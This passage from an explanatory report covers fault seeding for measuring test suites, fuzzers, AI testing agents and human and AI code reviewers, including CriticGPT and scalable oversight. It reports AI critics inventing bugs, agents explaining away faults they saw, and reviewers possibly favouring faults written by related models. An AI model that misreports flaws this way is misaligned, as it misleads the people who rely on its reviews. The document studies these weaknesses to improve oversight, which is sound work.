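Planting more faults would not solve this. With 45 of 50 planted faults found, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%, which gives an estimate of about 19 to 23 real faults. A larger sample would narrow that range around 20, even if the true number were 30.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a related formula for a search that finds all *S* planted faults. If the search has found no more than *k* real faults, the confidence that the program has at most *k* is *S* / (*S* + *k* + 1). With 19 planted faults and no real ones found, the confidence that there are none is 19/20, or 95%, because if there were one real fault, and all 20 faults were equally hard to find, the chance of finding the real one last would be only 1 in 20.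 If the real fault is much subtler than the planted ones, it will probably come last anyway, so finding the other 19 is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, made 408 copies with one planted error each, and measured how long each copy ran before failing. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which gave the assumption some support. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and some planted errors accidentally corrected a natural one.

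*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites earlier research showing that, in practice, the estimates have worked better for easy errors than for hard ones. This may be because people tend to plant errors that are simple to define.

The 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows how misleading the estimate could be on a large scale. Seven teams' AI systems searched open-source software for planted and real vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 63 planted vulnerabilities in the scored challenges. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. If the real vulnerabilities were as hard to find as the planted ones, there would be 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real ones in total, and only 3 would remain unfound. A DARPA interview gives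 70 planted vulnerabilities instead of 63, which would raise the number remaining to about 5.

Either number would be surprisingly low for 54 million lines of code. The planted vulnerabilities were probably easier to find, because 30 of the 63 were in marked code changes of at most 1,407 lines, which narrowed the search. If the systems found only a fifth of the real vulnerabilities, there were 90 and they missed 72.

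Testers can also estimate the total number of faults without planting any, by comparing what two reviewers find. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so if it finds half of all faults, there are 30. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of this method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others. Two runs of the same AI reviewer would not be independent. In *RTLReviewBench*, three models judged every module five times, and each gave the same verdict all five times on at least 93% of the modules.

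### Narrowing the gap

The most direct remedy is *calibration*, which means running the checker on some real faults as well. Even a small set can reveal a large gap. If a checker catches 95% of planted faults but only 14 of 20 real ones, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on real faults is about 46% to 88%, which excludes 95%. Showing that the miss rate is low takes more faults. A tester who wants 95% confidence that it is below 5% needs about 59 real faults, and the checker must catch them all.

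A team could then use the planted faults to track changes between calibrations. If a reviewer misses real faults at three times the rate of planted ones, a later version that misses 1% of planted faults might miss about 3% of real ones. That ratio may not hold for a different model, generator or kind of code, so the team would need to measure it again after a major change to any of these.

The real faults should preferably be ones that earlier checks missed and that later caused trouble in use, although these leave out faults nobody has noticed. Faults from the checker's own past reports are unsuitable, because the checker would score too well on faults it had already found.

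*Reweighting* adjusts the overall catch rate to the mix of faults in real work. The tester measures the catch rate for each type of planted fault, multiplies it by that type's share of real faults, and adds up the results. For the reviewer at the start of this section, this gives 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%.

The method works only if planted and real faults of the same type are equally hard to catch. It also can't account for types that the generator never produces. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the faults that a generator can imitate, and those types make up 80% of real faults. The reviewer's overall catch rate could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 20% it catches.

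Similar miss rates on planted and real faults don't show that the faults are alike. The models in *RTLReviewBench* missed 6 of 120 planted faults that swapped the two outcomes of a choice, but only 4 of 480 faults of the other five kinds. A test with only swap faults would have had a 5% miss rate, close to the 5.6% for real faults on the 42 designs, but there would be no reason to expect the two rates to be as close for another reviewer.

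A tester can also report results separately for easy and hard faults. Mahmud grouped the 22 pairs that at least six of the twelve models got wrong. All four of Claude Haiku 5.5's misses were in this group, so it missed 18% of these pairs and none of the other 92. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because Mahmud used the same models' mistakes to choose the pairs. With a new model, the split would show whether a low average miss rate hides a weakness on hard faults. For fuzzers, a tester could sort the planted bugs by their distance from easily reached code.

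### Choosing between checkers

To pick the better of two checkers, a team only needs to know which would catch more real faults, not how many each would miss. If real faults are harder to catch than planted ones, both checkers' catch rates may fall while their order stays the same. Just and colleagues' experiments support this for test suites, since suites that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones.

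The order can reverse when the checkers have different strengths. Suppose checker A catches 99% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones, while checker B catches 90% and 60%. With the same mixtures as at the start of this section, the results are:

| | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 91% | 44% |
| Checker B | 87% | 69% |

If checker B had been at least as good as checker A on both types of fault, A could not have come out ahead on any mix of the two. A team should therefore compare checkers on each type separately and be wary of an overall lead that comes from only one type.

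In *RTLReviewBench*, ranking the models by accuracy on the 42 designs gave nearly the same order for real and planted faults, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means the same order. But most of the errors were false alarms on correct modules, and both tests used the same correct modules. When the models are ranked by missed faults alone, the correlation is only about 0.2, and that ranking is unreliable because every model except Llama missed at most one planted fault. The fuzzer experiment can't settle the question either, because no fuzzer found any of the known real bugs, so the fuzzers can't be ranked on them.

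Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, found that debugging tools ranked differently on planted faults than on real ones. They compared seven tools that use test results to list the statements most likely to contain a fault. Metallaxis had the best average score on 2,995 planted faults but came sixth on 310 real faults from the same Java programs. The researchers also checked ten earlier claims that one tool was better than another. Seven held on the planted faults and none on the real ones, where four were reversed and six showed no significant difference.

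Metallaxis makes small changes to each statement and checks which of them affect the failing tests. This gave it an advantage on the planted faults, which were also small mechanical changes, because it could often undo one exactly, for example by turning a minus back into a plus. Almost no real fault can be undone that way. Its average on real faults also suffered from some very bad results, partly because it can't change certain kinds of statement. When the researchers ranked the tools on each fault separately and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first on real faults too.

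An AI reviewer could gain a similar advantage if it or a closely related model wrote the planted faults and left patterns that the reviewer recognises. A team can check for this by testing reviewers on faults from several unrelated generators, much as BugSourceBench tests repair models on bugs from four sources. If the ranking of the reviewers changes with the generator, the team needs real faults to choose a reviewer.

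## How do generated defects measure test suites and automated testers?

A mutation score measures a test suite, but the defective variants that pass the tests are often more useful, because each one contains a specific fault that the tests miss. An engineer or a language model can write a test that catches it. Researchers also plant faults to measure automated testers, such as AI agents that explore an application and report what is broken.

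If the payment-only variant of the payment tool survived, the team would add the test with 90 already spent and a payment of 20, which passes on the original and fails on the variant. The team can then delete the variant and keep the test. If somebody later rewrites the tool and forgets to count earlier spending, the test will fail before the change reaches users. A mistake that breaks something that used to work is called a *regression*.

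The method treats the original as correct. If the tool already had the payment-only rule, a test generated this way would pass only if the tool allowed the payment, so it would fail once somebody fixed the rule. The method therefore protects behaviour that already works. It finds an existing fault only if someone reads the new test and notices that the expected answer is wrong.

### Turning a privacy concern into tests

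Meta's system for guarding against privacy faults, called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), automates this process. The engineer's plain-text concern may come from a regulation, a user requirement or an earlier bug. In the deployment that Foster and colleagues describe, the concerns came from past privacy bugs. ACH works through one class (a unit of code) at a time:

1. A language model receives the class, its existing tests and the earlier bug, and writes a version of the class with a similar bug.
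2. ACH keeps this variant only if it compiles and passes the existing tests.
3. Meta's equivalence detector removes variants that it judges harmless.
4. The model writes a new test. ACH keeps the test only if it passes every time on the original and fails on the variant.

The last step limits the harm from the equivalence detector's mistakes. No valid test can tell an equivalent variant from the original, so an equivalent variant that the detector misses wastes computing time but never reaches an engineer.

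Meta ran ACH on Android code from seven platforms, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, between late October and the end of December 2024.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes examined | 10,795 |
| Variants generated | 31,677 |
| Variants that compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Variants judged non-equivalent | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a variant | 571 |

ACH stopped at the first variant of each class that compiled and passed the tests, so it looked for at most one gap per class. It wrote a successful test for only 12% of the variants it judged non-equivalent, or about 15% after correcting for equivalent ones the detector missed. Most of the other variants were probably real faults that the model failed to write a test for. ACH's 571 tests each closed a gap, but many more gaps remained.

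Almost half of the new tests (277) covered no code that the old tests had missed. They caught faults by using different inputs or checking results more closely, so a team that judged tests only by coverage would have discarded them. An earlier Meta tool that writes tests to increase coverage produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5% for ACH, but its tests detected only 2.4% of the variants. That comparison favours ACH because it wrote its tests for those variants.

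### What acceptance by engineers shows

In December 2024, WhatsApp and Messenger engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). They also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy, judging 63 (36%) possibly or definitely relevant and 64 definitely irrelevant.

The engineers evidently accepted many tests that had little to do with privacy. Their main reasons, according to their comments, were that a test ran non-trivial code that no other test ran or that it checked a tricky special case. They tended to reject tests of trivial code and tests written in an outdated style. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a test is worth keeping, but not that it addresses the original concern.

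Acceptance also depended on the team. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp engineers rated a slightly larger share of theirs as relevant to privacy (39% versus 33%). Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams have different cultures. Another company could easily get a very different acceptance rate from equally good tests.

None of these figures shows that the tests prevented a privacy failure. To find out, Meta would have to count the later changes that the tests blocked and check which were mistakes, since a regression test also fails when somebody changes the behaviour on purpose. The deployment data end only weeks after the reviews, too early for such a count.

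### Showing the generator the tests

ACH's prompt includes the existing tests and asks for a privacy bug, but it doesn't tell the model to write one that passes those tests. About 29% of the variants compiled and passed them. Kiele and colleagues did give their generators that instruction in an experiment on short Python problems, and they confirmed the faults with hidden tests from a collection called EvalPlus.

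The study compared four prompts, which varied in whether the model saw the ordinary tests and whether it reasoned in free form or filled in a template. In the free-form version with tests, the model looked for a blind spot in the tests, planned a small change, and reasoned through each test without running it. The template with tests had fields that included what the tests cover, two or three blind spots, and the expected result of every test. The template without tests had fields only for a summary of the function and a plan.

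The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, on the two collections of problems:

| Prompt | Confirmed faults, 164 problems | Confirmed faults, 378 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests shown, free-form | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Tests shown, template | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Tests not shown, free-form | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Tests not shown, template | 4.3% | 10.1% |

Showing the tests to the models helped all of them, though some much less than others. GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 5.5% to 31.7% on the first collection with the free-form prompt, but reached only 16.5% with the template. About 4% to 6% of the variants from the rule-based tool mutmut were confirmed faults.

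When the model saw the tests, it produced more faults that those tests missed, but the faults weren't clearly subtler. With or without access to the tests, a typical confirmed fault failed between a tenth and a third of the hidden tests. A tester with a few more varied inputs would still have caught many of the faults that the visible tests missed.

A generator that reads the tests is useful for finding gaps in a suite but not for grading it, because the generator chooses faults that the suite misses. Almost any suite would get a terrible mutation score against it, so the score would be a poor measure of how many ordinary mistakes the suite catches. The suites in this experiment were also thin, and Kiele and colleagues didn't vary their strength, so it isn't clear how quickly the generator's success would fall as suites became more thorough.

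### A test writer against a fault writer

A new test can close one gap and leave others open, so it makes sense to repeat the process. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, built AdverTest, a system in which two language-model agents take turns. One writes tests, and the other writes variants that each change one line, concentrating on lines that no test runs and lines where earlier variants survived. The test writer, which always has the last turn, then receives a description of each surviving variant and tries to write a test that detects it.

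AdverTest's evaluation used 200 real Java bugs from Defects4J. A bug counted as detected if at least one generated test failed on the buggy program but not on the repaired one. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AdverTest detected about 67% of the bugs. HITS, another language-model tool, detected 61%, and EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests that run as much code as possible, detected 44%. EvoSuite's tests ran more of the code than AdverTest's but detected fewer bugs, which again shows that coverage is a poor measure of whether a test checks the right thing.

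On 50 of the bugs, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system, using a different model, GPT-OSS-120B:

| Version | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 27 |
| Variants from the rule-based tool Major | 23 |
| Test writer knows that variants survived, but not which | 20 |
| Test writer sees only the lines that no test runs | 17 |
| No rounds after the first tests | 13 |

The repeated rounds doubled the number of bugs detected. Replacing the language model's variants with rule-based ones reduced the number detected by only four, so on this evidence a team that already has a rule-based tool could get much of the benefit by giving the tool's surviving variants to a test writer.

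All the detection rates depend on access to the repaired program, which a team looking for an unknown bug doesn't have. Every tool in the comparison wrote its tests for that program, and AdverTest also made its variants from it. For example, a charting library used to crash when a block was wider than the space available, and the repaired code uses `Math.max` to prevent this. AdverTest's fault writer removed that call in one variant and replaced it with `Math.min` in another, which recreated the old bug, and the test writer then wrote a test that caught it. Chang and colleagues say that most bugs didn't involve variants of lines added by the repair, but the 67% is still best read as the share of past bugs that the tests would catch if somebody reintroduced them.

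### Gaps in the tests of a security chip

A mistake in a manufactured chip may be permanent, while engineers can correct most software after release. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) reports that chip designers therefore spend more than half of their development time on checking. The paper's system plants bugs in chip designs so that engineers can train debugging tools and look for weak tests.

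BugGen first divides a design into regions. Language-model agents then choose a region and one of eight kinds of bug, such as a missing assignment or a loop that starts at the wrong position, and write the change. If the changed design doesn't compile or passes every test, BugGen undoes the change and tries again.

The researchers ran it with GPT-4o Mini on five blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. It produced 500 validated bugs, each made of two related changes that together caused at least one existing test to fail. It made about 18 bugs per hour, and simulating the chip took most of that time.

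The evidence about weak tests comes from changes that BugGen was set up to reject. Of 1,000 changes on the first attempt, 538 caused a test failure, 358 didn't compile, and 104 compiled but passed every test. These 104 are separate from the 500 validated bugs. They were very unevenly spread:

| Block | Caught by a test | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption control | 81 | 72 |
| ROM control | 145 | 18 |
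| One-time-programmable memory control | 110 | 14 |
| I2C bus monitor | 85 | 0 |
| USB control | 117 | 0 |

Jasper and colleagues treat the 104 as bugs that the tests missed, but they report no check for equivalent variants, so some of the changes may be harmless. One of the AES modules, for example, has lines that only handle unused inputs, and changing them might have no effect. Engineers have good reason to look first at the block where the changes are concentrated, but the number of real gaps could be well below 72. The same doubt applies to a comparison on a small memory design, where 36 of BugGen's changes passed every test, compared with only 2 from the commercial tool Certitude.

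*BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) moves most decisions from the language model to ordinary algorithms, which choose the line and the kind of bug, rule out combinations that can't compile, and spread the changes across each file. The model only writes the edits, up to three per request. On the AES block with DeepSeek V4 Flash, this reduced the number of tokens used per accepted bug from about 81,000 to 5,300. Across the comparisons that both versions completed, the new version used 6.8 to 15.4 times fewer tokens.

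To save simulation time, BugGen 2.0 also makes more variants at lines where a bug has already caused failures, simulates some of them, and estimates how many of the rest would fail a test. For a processor design, it estimated that 906 of 962 variants would fail, and full simulation found 916. In a separate trial on the AES block, it estimated 258, and the true number was 300. Even an accurate total doesn't identify which variants are defective, so a tester who needs a reliable label for each one still has to simulate them all.

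The new version is less suited to finding weak tests. It accepts an initial bug only if at least two existing tests fail, so those tests would score 100% on the accepted bugs no matter how many others they miss. In one run on the AES block, 23 candidates compiled but caused fewer than two tests to fail. An engineer who wanted to improve the tests would start with those candidates.

### Controllers for doors and pacemakers

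Equivalent and duplicate variants waste more time when tests are slow. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), one test of a pacemaker controller covers 300 seconds of signals. An equivalent variant has to go through every test before anyone can suspect that it is harmless, and testing a duplicate repeats work already done.

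BERTiMuS changes the settings of blocks in a Simulink diagram. Valle and colleagues generated variants of Stateflow diagrams, which describe a Simulink controller as a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. For example, a refrigerator controller moves from "closed" to "open" when the door sensor reads 1, and a variant might reverse that condition. They converted each diagram to text, asked a language model for changed versions, and converted the answers back to diagrams.

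One study requested 38,400 variants of four controllers (door, refrigerator, elevator and pacemaker) from eight language models released in 2023 and 2024. It compared these with 800 variants made by 19 hand-written rules.

Between 92% and 98.5% of the rule-based variants compiled, compared with 55% to 90% for the language models, which sometimes invented variables or referred to states that didn't exist. But the rules also produced more redundant variants. On the pacemaker, 34% of the rule-based variants were duplicates and 6.5% were equivalent to the original, compared with 7% and 2.7% for GPT-4o.

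GPT-4o was the only one of the eight language models to produce fewer equivalent variants than the rules on all four controllers, although the paper's summary attributes this advantage to language models in general. GPT-3.5 did far worse on all four, mostly because it often returned the diagram unchanged when it was free to edit any part. About 60% of its variants were equivalent in that setting, compared with about 5% when the prompt named the state or transition to change. Naming the state or transition barely affected equivalence for GPT-4o, but it lowered the share of variants that compiled from 90% to 74%. The best prompt therefore depends on the model, and a team using a current model would need to repeat the comparison.

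### Agents that explore web applications

Some testers use an application as a person would and report anything that seems wrong, instead of writing tests. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents do this by planting defects in 20 web applications. Ten are open-source projects and ten are imitations of commercial products such as Gmail.

To make the defects realistic, the researchers collected 3,595 bug fixes from 22 projects and had a language model derive 26 defect patterns from a sample of them, such as a button disconnected from the code behind it. Another model call applied a pattern to a suitable place in one of the applications and recorded the correct behaviour, the visible symptom and the steps to reproduce it. A program then carried out those steps on the clean and defective versions, and a model compared the screenshots. People checked 103 of the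 defects and kept 95.

An agent receives a running application and a general instruction to look for defects, but no description of what the application is supposed to do. It sees only screenshots and can take up to 300 actions, such as clicks and keystrokes.

| Agent | Planted defects found |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.3% |
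| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 6.3% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent software, with its own planning and memory. The other six models ran in a simple program that gave them their last three screenshots, their notes and a list of pages visited. The software around the model made a larger difference than the choice between the two best models in the simple program.

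These figures don't penalise false reports, so an agent that reported everything as a defect could score well. False reports are hard to count because the applications may contain bugs that nobody planted. The ranking may also favour Opus 5.5, since Sonnet 5.5, a model from the same company, wrote the defects. That wouldn't explain the gap between the two agents that used Opus 5.5.

To find a defect, an agent has to reach the right screen, do whatever triggers the fault, and recognise that the result is wrong. The two Opus 5.5 agents differed most in the last step:

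| | Claude Code | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Defects reached | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Share of those that it triggered | 87.8% | 81.2% |
| Share of triggered defects that it reported | 87.3% | 61.5% |

Agents often saw a fault and explained it away. In one application, clicking on a contact opened the next person's chat. An agent clicked on "Alex John", landed in Taylor's chat, and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another application converted 421 into the Roman numeral for 420, and the agent wrote that the converter was working normally.

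Other defects needed a combination of actions that the agents didn't try. A "Create" button stopped working whenever the search box contained text, and none of the models in the simple program found this defect. Defects that appeared only on a later screen were also hard to find. Claude Code found half of them, compared with about 75% of those that appeared immediately, although there were only eight delayed defects. All seven agents missed the same 18 defects.

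Raising the limit from 300 actions to 500 improved the result of Claude Code, the best agent, by only about 3 percentage points. Repairing defects was much easier than detecting them. When given its own reports of the 69 defects it had found, Claude Code fixed 67, and its changes for the other two were arguably valid alternatives.

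## How do generated defects measure human and AI reviewers?

Planted faults can also show how much people and AI models miss when they review work. People increasingly have to judge AI-generated code, data and analyses that they could not easily have produced themselves, and they often ask a second model to help.

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters can't see a certain kind of bug, training won't discourage it. *Scalable oversight* is research on helping people judge work they can't reliably check alone.

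### OpenAI's critic study

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that comments on code written by ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, but the code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check.

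To get cases with a known answer, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The rule mainly screens out bugs that the critic almost always finds. If a critic finds a bug 90% of the time, the chance that it misses at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For a bug it finds half the time, the chance is 88%. Bugs collected this way were noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

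Knowing the bug also made the ratings more reliable. Contractors who rated critiques of the same code agreed much more on whether a critique pointed out the planted bug than on whether it was thorough, which a rater can't judge without knowing everything wrong with the code. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug with a description. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on real bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings caused this.

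An edit can leave traces that reveal a planted bug. To check for this, the researchers trained classifiers, called *discriminators*, to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no simple traces. Larger models did better, which could mean that they understood the bugs or that they noticed traces of the editing. The discriminators were also poor predictors of which bugs critics could find. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

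The researchers also used real bugs that ChatGPT had written and a contractor had already caught. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find. Part of the difference comes from how the bugs were selected, since the real set left out any bugs the contractors had missed and the three-attempt check removed easy bugs from the planted set.

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The selection process had removed bugs that were easy for a model but not those that were easy only for people, which makes this result more striking. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries.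 On real bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly they favoured length. People who edited CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims.

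Training on planted bugs taught one version of CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare in the planted set. As a result, it did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on real ones.

### When a model plants the bugs

People wrote the planted bugs in OpenAI's study, and McAleese and colleagues call the difference between these bugs and ChatGPT's own errors an important weakness. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which could make the bugs more like the mistakes that models make by accident.

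Generated bugs aren't guaranteed to be realistic. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for a bug, they got mostly superficial one-line bugs, and the generator that Choi and colleagues trained drifted towards unrealistic ones. The tester also has to confirm that the model planted the bug it describes.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows how people's responses can differ, using a study of 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. If the code failed hidden tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the same model planted a bug, and the system checked that the altered code still ran but failed a test.

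Students more often fixed planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed than after a real failure. After a real failure, which may mean that the whole program solves the wrong problem, they more often rewrote their description of the task. The students knew to expect mistakes and could see a failing test, so the study measured repair, not detection. But planted slips could differ from real failures in a review exercise too, and an exercise made only of planted slips would show little about whether reviewers notice a misunderstood task.

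### What recent reviewers catch and miss

Three studies from November 2026 tested newer AI reviewers. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 584 real defects from open-source Python projects, matched each to an earlier code change, and scored reviewers on a verified subset of 174. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used real errors by coding agents. Their reviewers judged 55 wrong and 35 correct repairs to Django, a web framework. All 90 repairs passed a benchmark's usual tests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used both real errors in model-written code and faults planted in scientific reports and data.

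A fourth study, *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), used only planted defects. It tested eight models on changes to AI-written research code. The table includes the 47 defects that reached the AI reviewer after automatic checks.

| Study | Defects | Defective items caught | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues, best systems | real | about 33% of 174 | not measured |
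| Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | real | 55% of 55 | 6% of 35 |
| Dong, short Python functions, eight readings | real | 30% of 110 | 16% of 150 |
| Dong, steps of scientific programs, eight readings | real | 73% of 81 | 36% of 150 |
| Dong, invented results in reports, four readings | planted | 92% of 25 | 16% of 74 |
| Dong, data tables, four readings | planted | 46% of 140 | 3% of 140 |
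| Astrophysics code, range across eight models | planted | 66% to 98% of 47 | 0% to 58% of 69 |

The table shows that no single catch rate describes AI reviewers in general. It doesn't show whether planted defects are easier to catch, because the tasks and models differ too much.

The defects in *CR-Bench-v2* were probably hard to spot, because each project had already accepted the faulty change. The researchers' own review systems could read the code but not run it, and the strongest model they used, GPT-5.2, dated from 2025. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. Developers could therefore be happy with a reviewer that misses most defects. Some of the misses may not be genuine, because the researchers traced each defect to the change that last touched the repaired lines, and an earlier change may have introduced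 the defect.

Shen and colleagues let their reviewers run code and varied the effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong repairs at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. It rejected 2 of the 35 correct repairs at every level. The smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accepted about half of the wrong repairs at high effort.

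It's unclear how many of these were real mistakes. The researchers used a model to judge whether the original bug report required the behaviour that each wrong repair lacked. The answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 repairs and no for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Across all three models, 290 reviews accepted a wrong repair, and 111 of them described its fault in their comments.

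Dong found a similar ambiguity in short Python functions. Models from three families missed 57 of the defects every time they read the code. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task didn't make clear what the program should do.

A tester can avoid this ambiguity by planting a fault that breaks a written requirement and giving that requirement to the reviewer, who may otherwise have to guess what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in small sets of five Python functions. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. When the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. The payment-only rule, for example, would be correct if the limit applied to single payments.

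The wording of the task also affects how often an AI reviewer flags code. When Dong's prompt described a whole scientific problem but supplied code for only one step, the AI auditor flagged 88% of the defective steps and 69% of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that the step didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt made clear that only the step was under review, the rates fell to 73% and 36%.

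Planted faults also show which kinds of checks a reviewer does well. In 49 of Dong's altered reports, the report, the results file and the program's log disagreed. A simple program that matched each number to its source caught all 49. In another 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, so the matching program caught none. The AI auditor flagged 23 of these, usually by recalculating the result. But in data tables, it missed all 20 cases of duplicated rows and all 20 cases of shuffled values in one column.

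### Designing a review exercise

A team testing whether its reviewers would notice a fault in the payment tool needs correct versions as well as defective ones, so that it can count false alarms. The most useful comparison is a *matched pair*, as in *RTLReviewBench*, with the correct and defective versions shown separately so that reviewers can't find the change by comparing them. If a model rewrote the code to plant the fault, the team should also have the model rewrite the correct version without adding a fault. Otherwise reviewers could learn to recognise the model's style.

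The review should be *blind*. Reviewers shouldn't know which versions are defective or how many are, and whoever grades their explanations shouldn't know which reviewer wrote them. Human reviewers should record their verdicts before seeing an AI reviewer's comments, which could influence them.

A reviewer should get credit only for naming the actual fault. For the payment-only variant, "it ignores earlier spending" counts, but a complaint about negative amounts doesn't. In the astrophysics study, 295 of 308 rejections named the planted defect. In the study by Shen and colleagues, only 146 of 205 rejections fully named the fault that the stricter tests had exposed. Opus at high effort rejected 55% of the wrong repairs but named that fault in only 40% of those repairs. Some of the other rejections may have identified a different real fault, so the team should record those separately.

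The correct versions need checking too. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, and 8 of the 12 contained defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels after the reviews and changed 11, some in each direction. They rechecked every label because, if they had rechecked only those a reviewer disagreed with, every correction would have improved the reviewer's score.

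The team should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate with confidence intervals. If a reviewer misses 3 of 100 defective items and rejects 13 of 100 correct ones, the 95% intervals are about 1% to 8% for the miss rate and 8% to 21% for the false-alarm rate. For Opus at high effort, the intervals are about 33% to 58% for the miss rate and 2% to 19% for the false-alarm rate.

These intervals assume that the items are independent. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims by an AI review system, but the claims came from only 8 cases, so Kwon declined to use them to put an upper limit on the error rate. Eight cases were also too few to compare reviewers. When two equally good reviewers differ on five cases, one of them will win all five by chance 1 time in 16, which is more often than the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20.

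### Why most flagged changes can be correct

Exercises often contain similar numbers of defective and correct items, but in ordinary work defects are usually much rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a reviewer has a 3% miss rate and a 13% false-alarm rate. On average, the reviewer flags 48.5 of the defective changes and 123.5 of the 950 correct ones, so only 28% of the 172 flagged changes are defective. If half of the 1,000 changes were defective, 88% of the flagged changes would be.

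If *p* is the share of changes that are defective, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged changes that are defective = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table applies this formula to several reviewers, again with 50 defective changes in 1,000. The last two rows assume that error rates from the studies above would stay the same in this mix.

| Reviewer | Defective changes caught | Correct changes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
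|---|---|---|---|
| 3% misses, 13% false alarms | 48.5 | 123.5 | 28% |
| No misses, 13% false alarms | 50 | 123.5 | 29% |
| 3% misses, 1% false alarms | 48.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| Opus 5.5 at high effort, Django repairs | 27 | 54 | 33% |
| Dong's auditor, short Python functions | 15 | 152 | 9% |

Removing every miss barely changes the share of flags that are right, while cutting false alarms to 1% triples it. The first reviewer is still useful because only one or two of the 828 changes it accepts are defective, but somebody has to look at the 172 it flags. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer said that when a tool produces too many false alarms, people start ignoring its feedback and miss the real problems.

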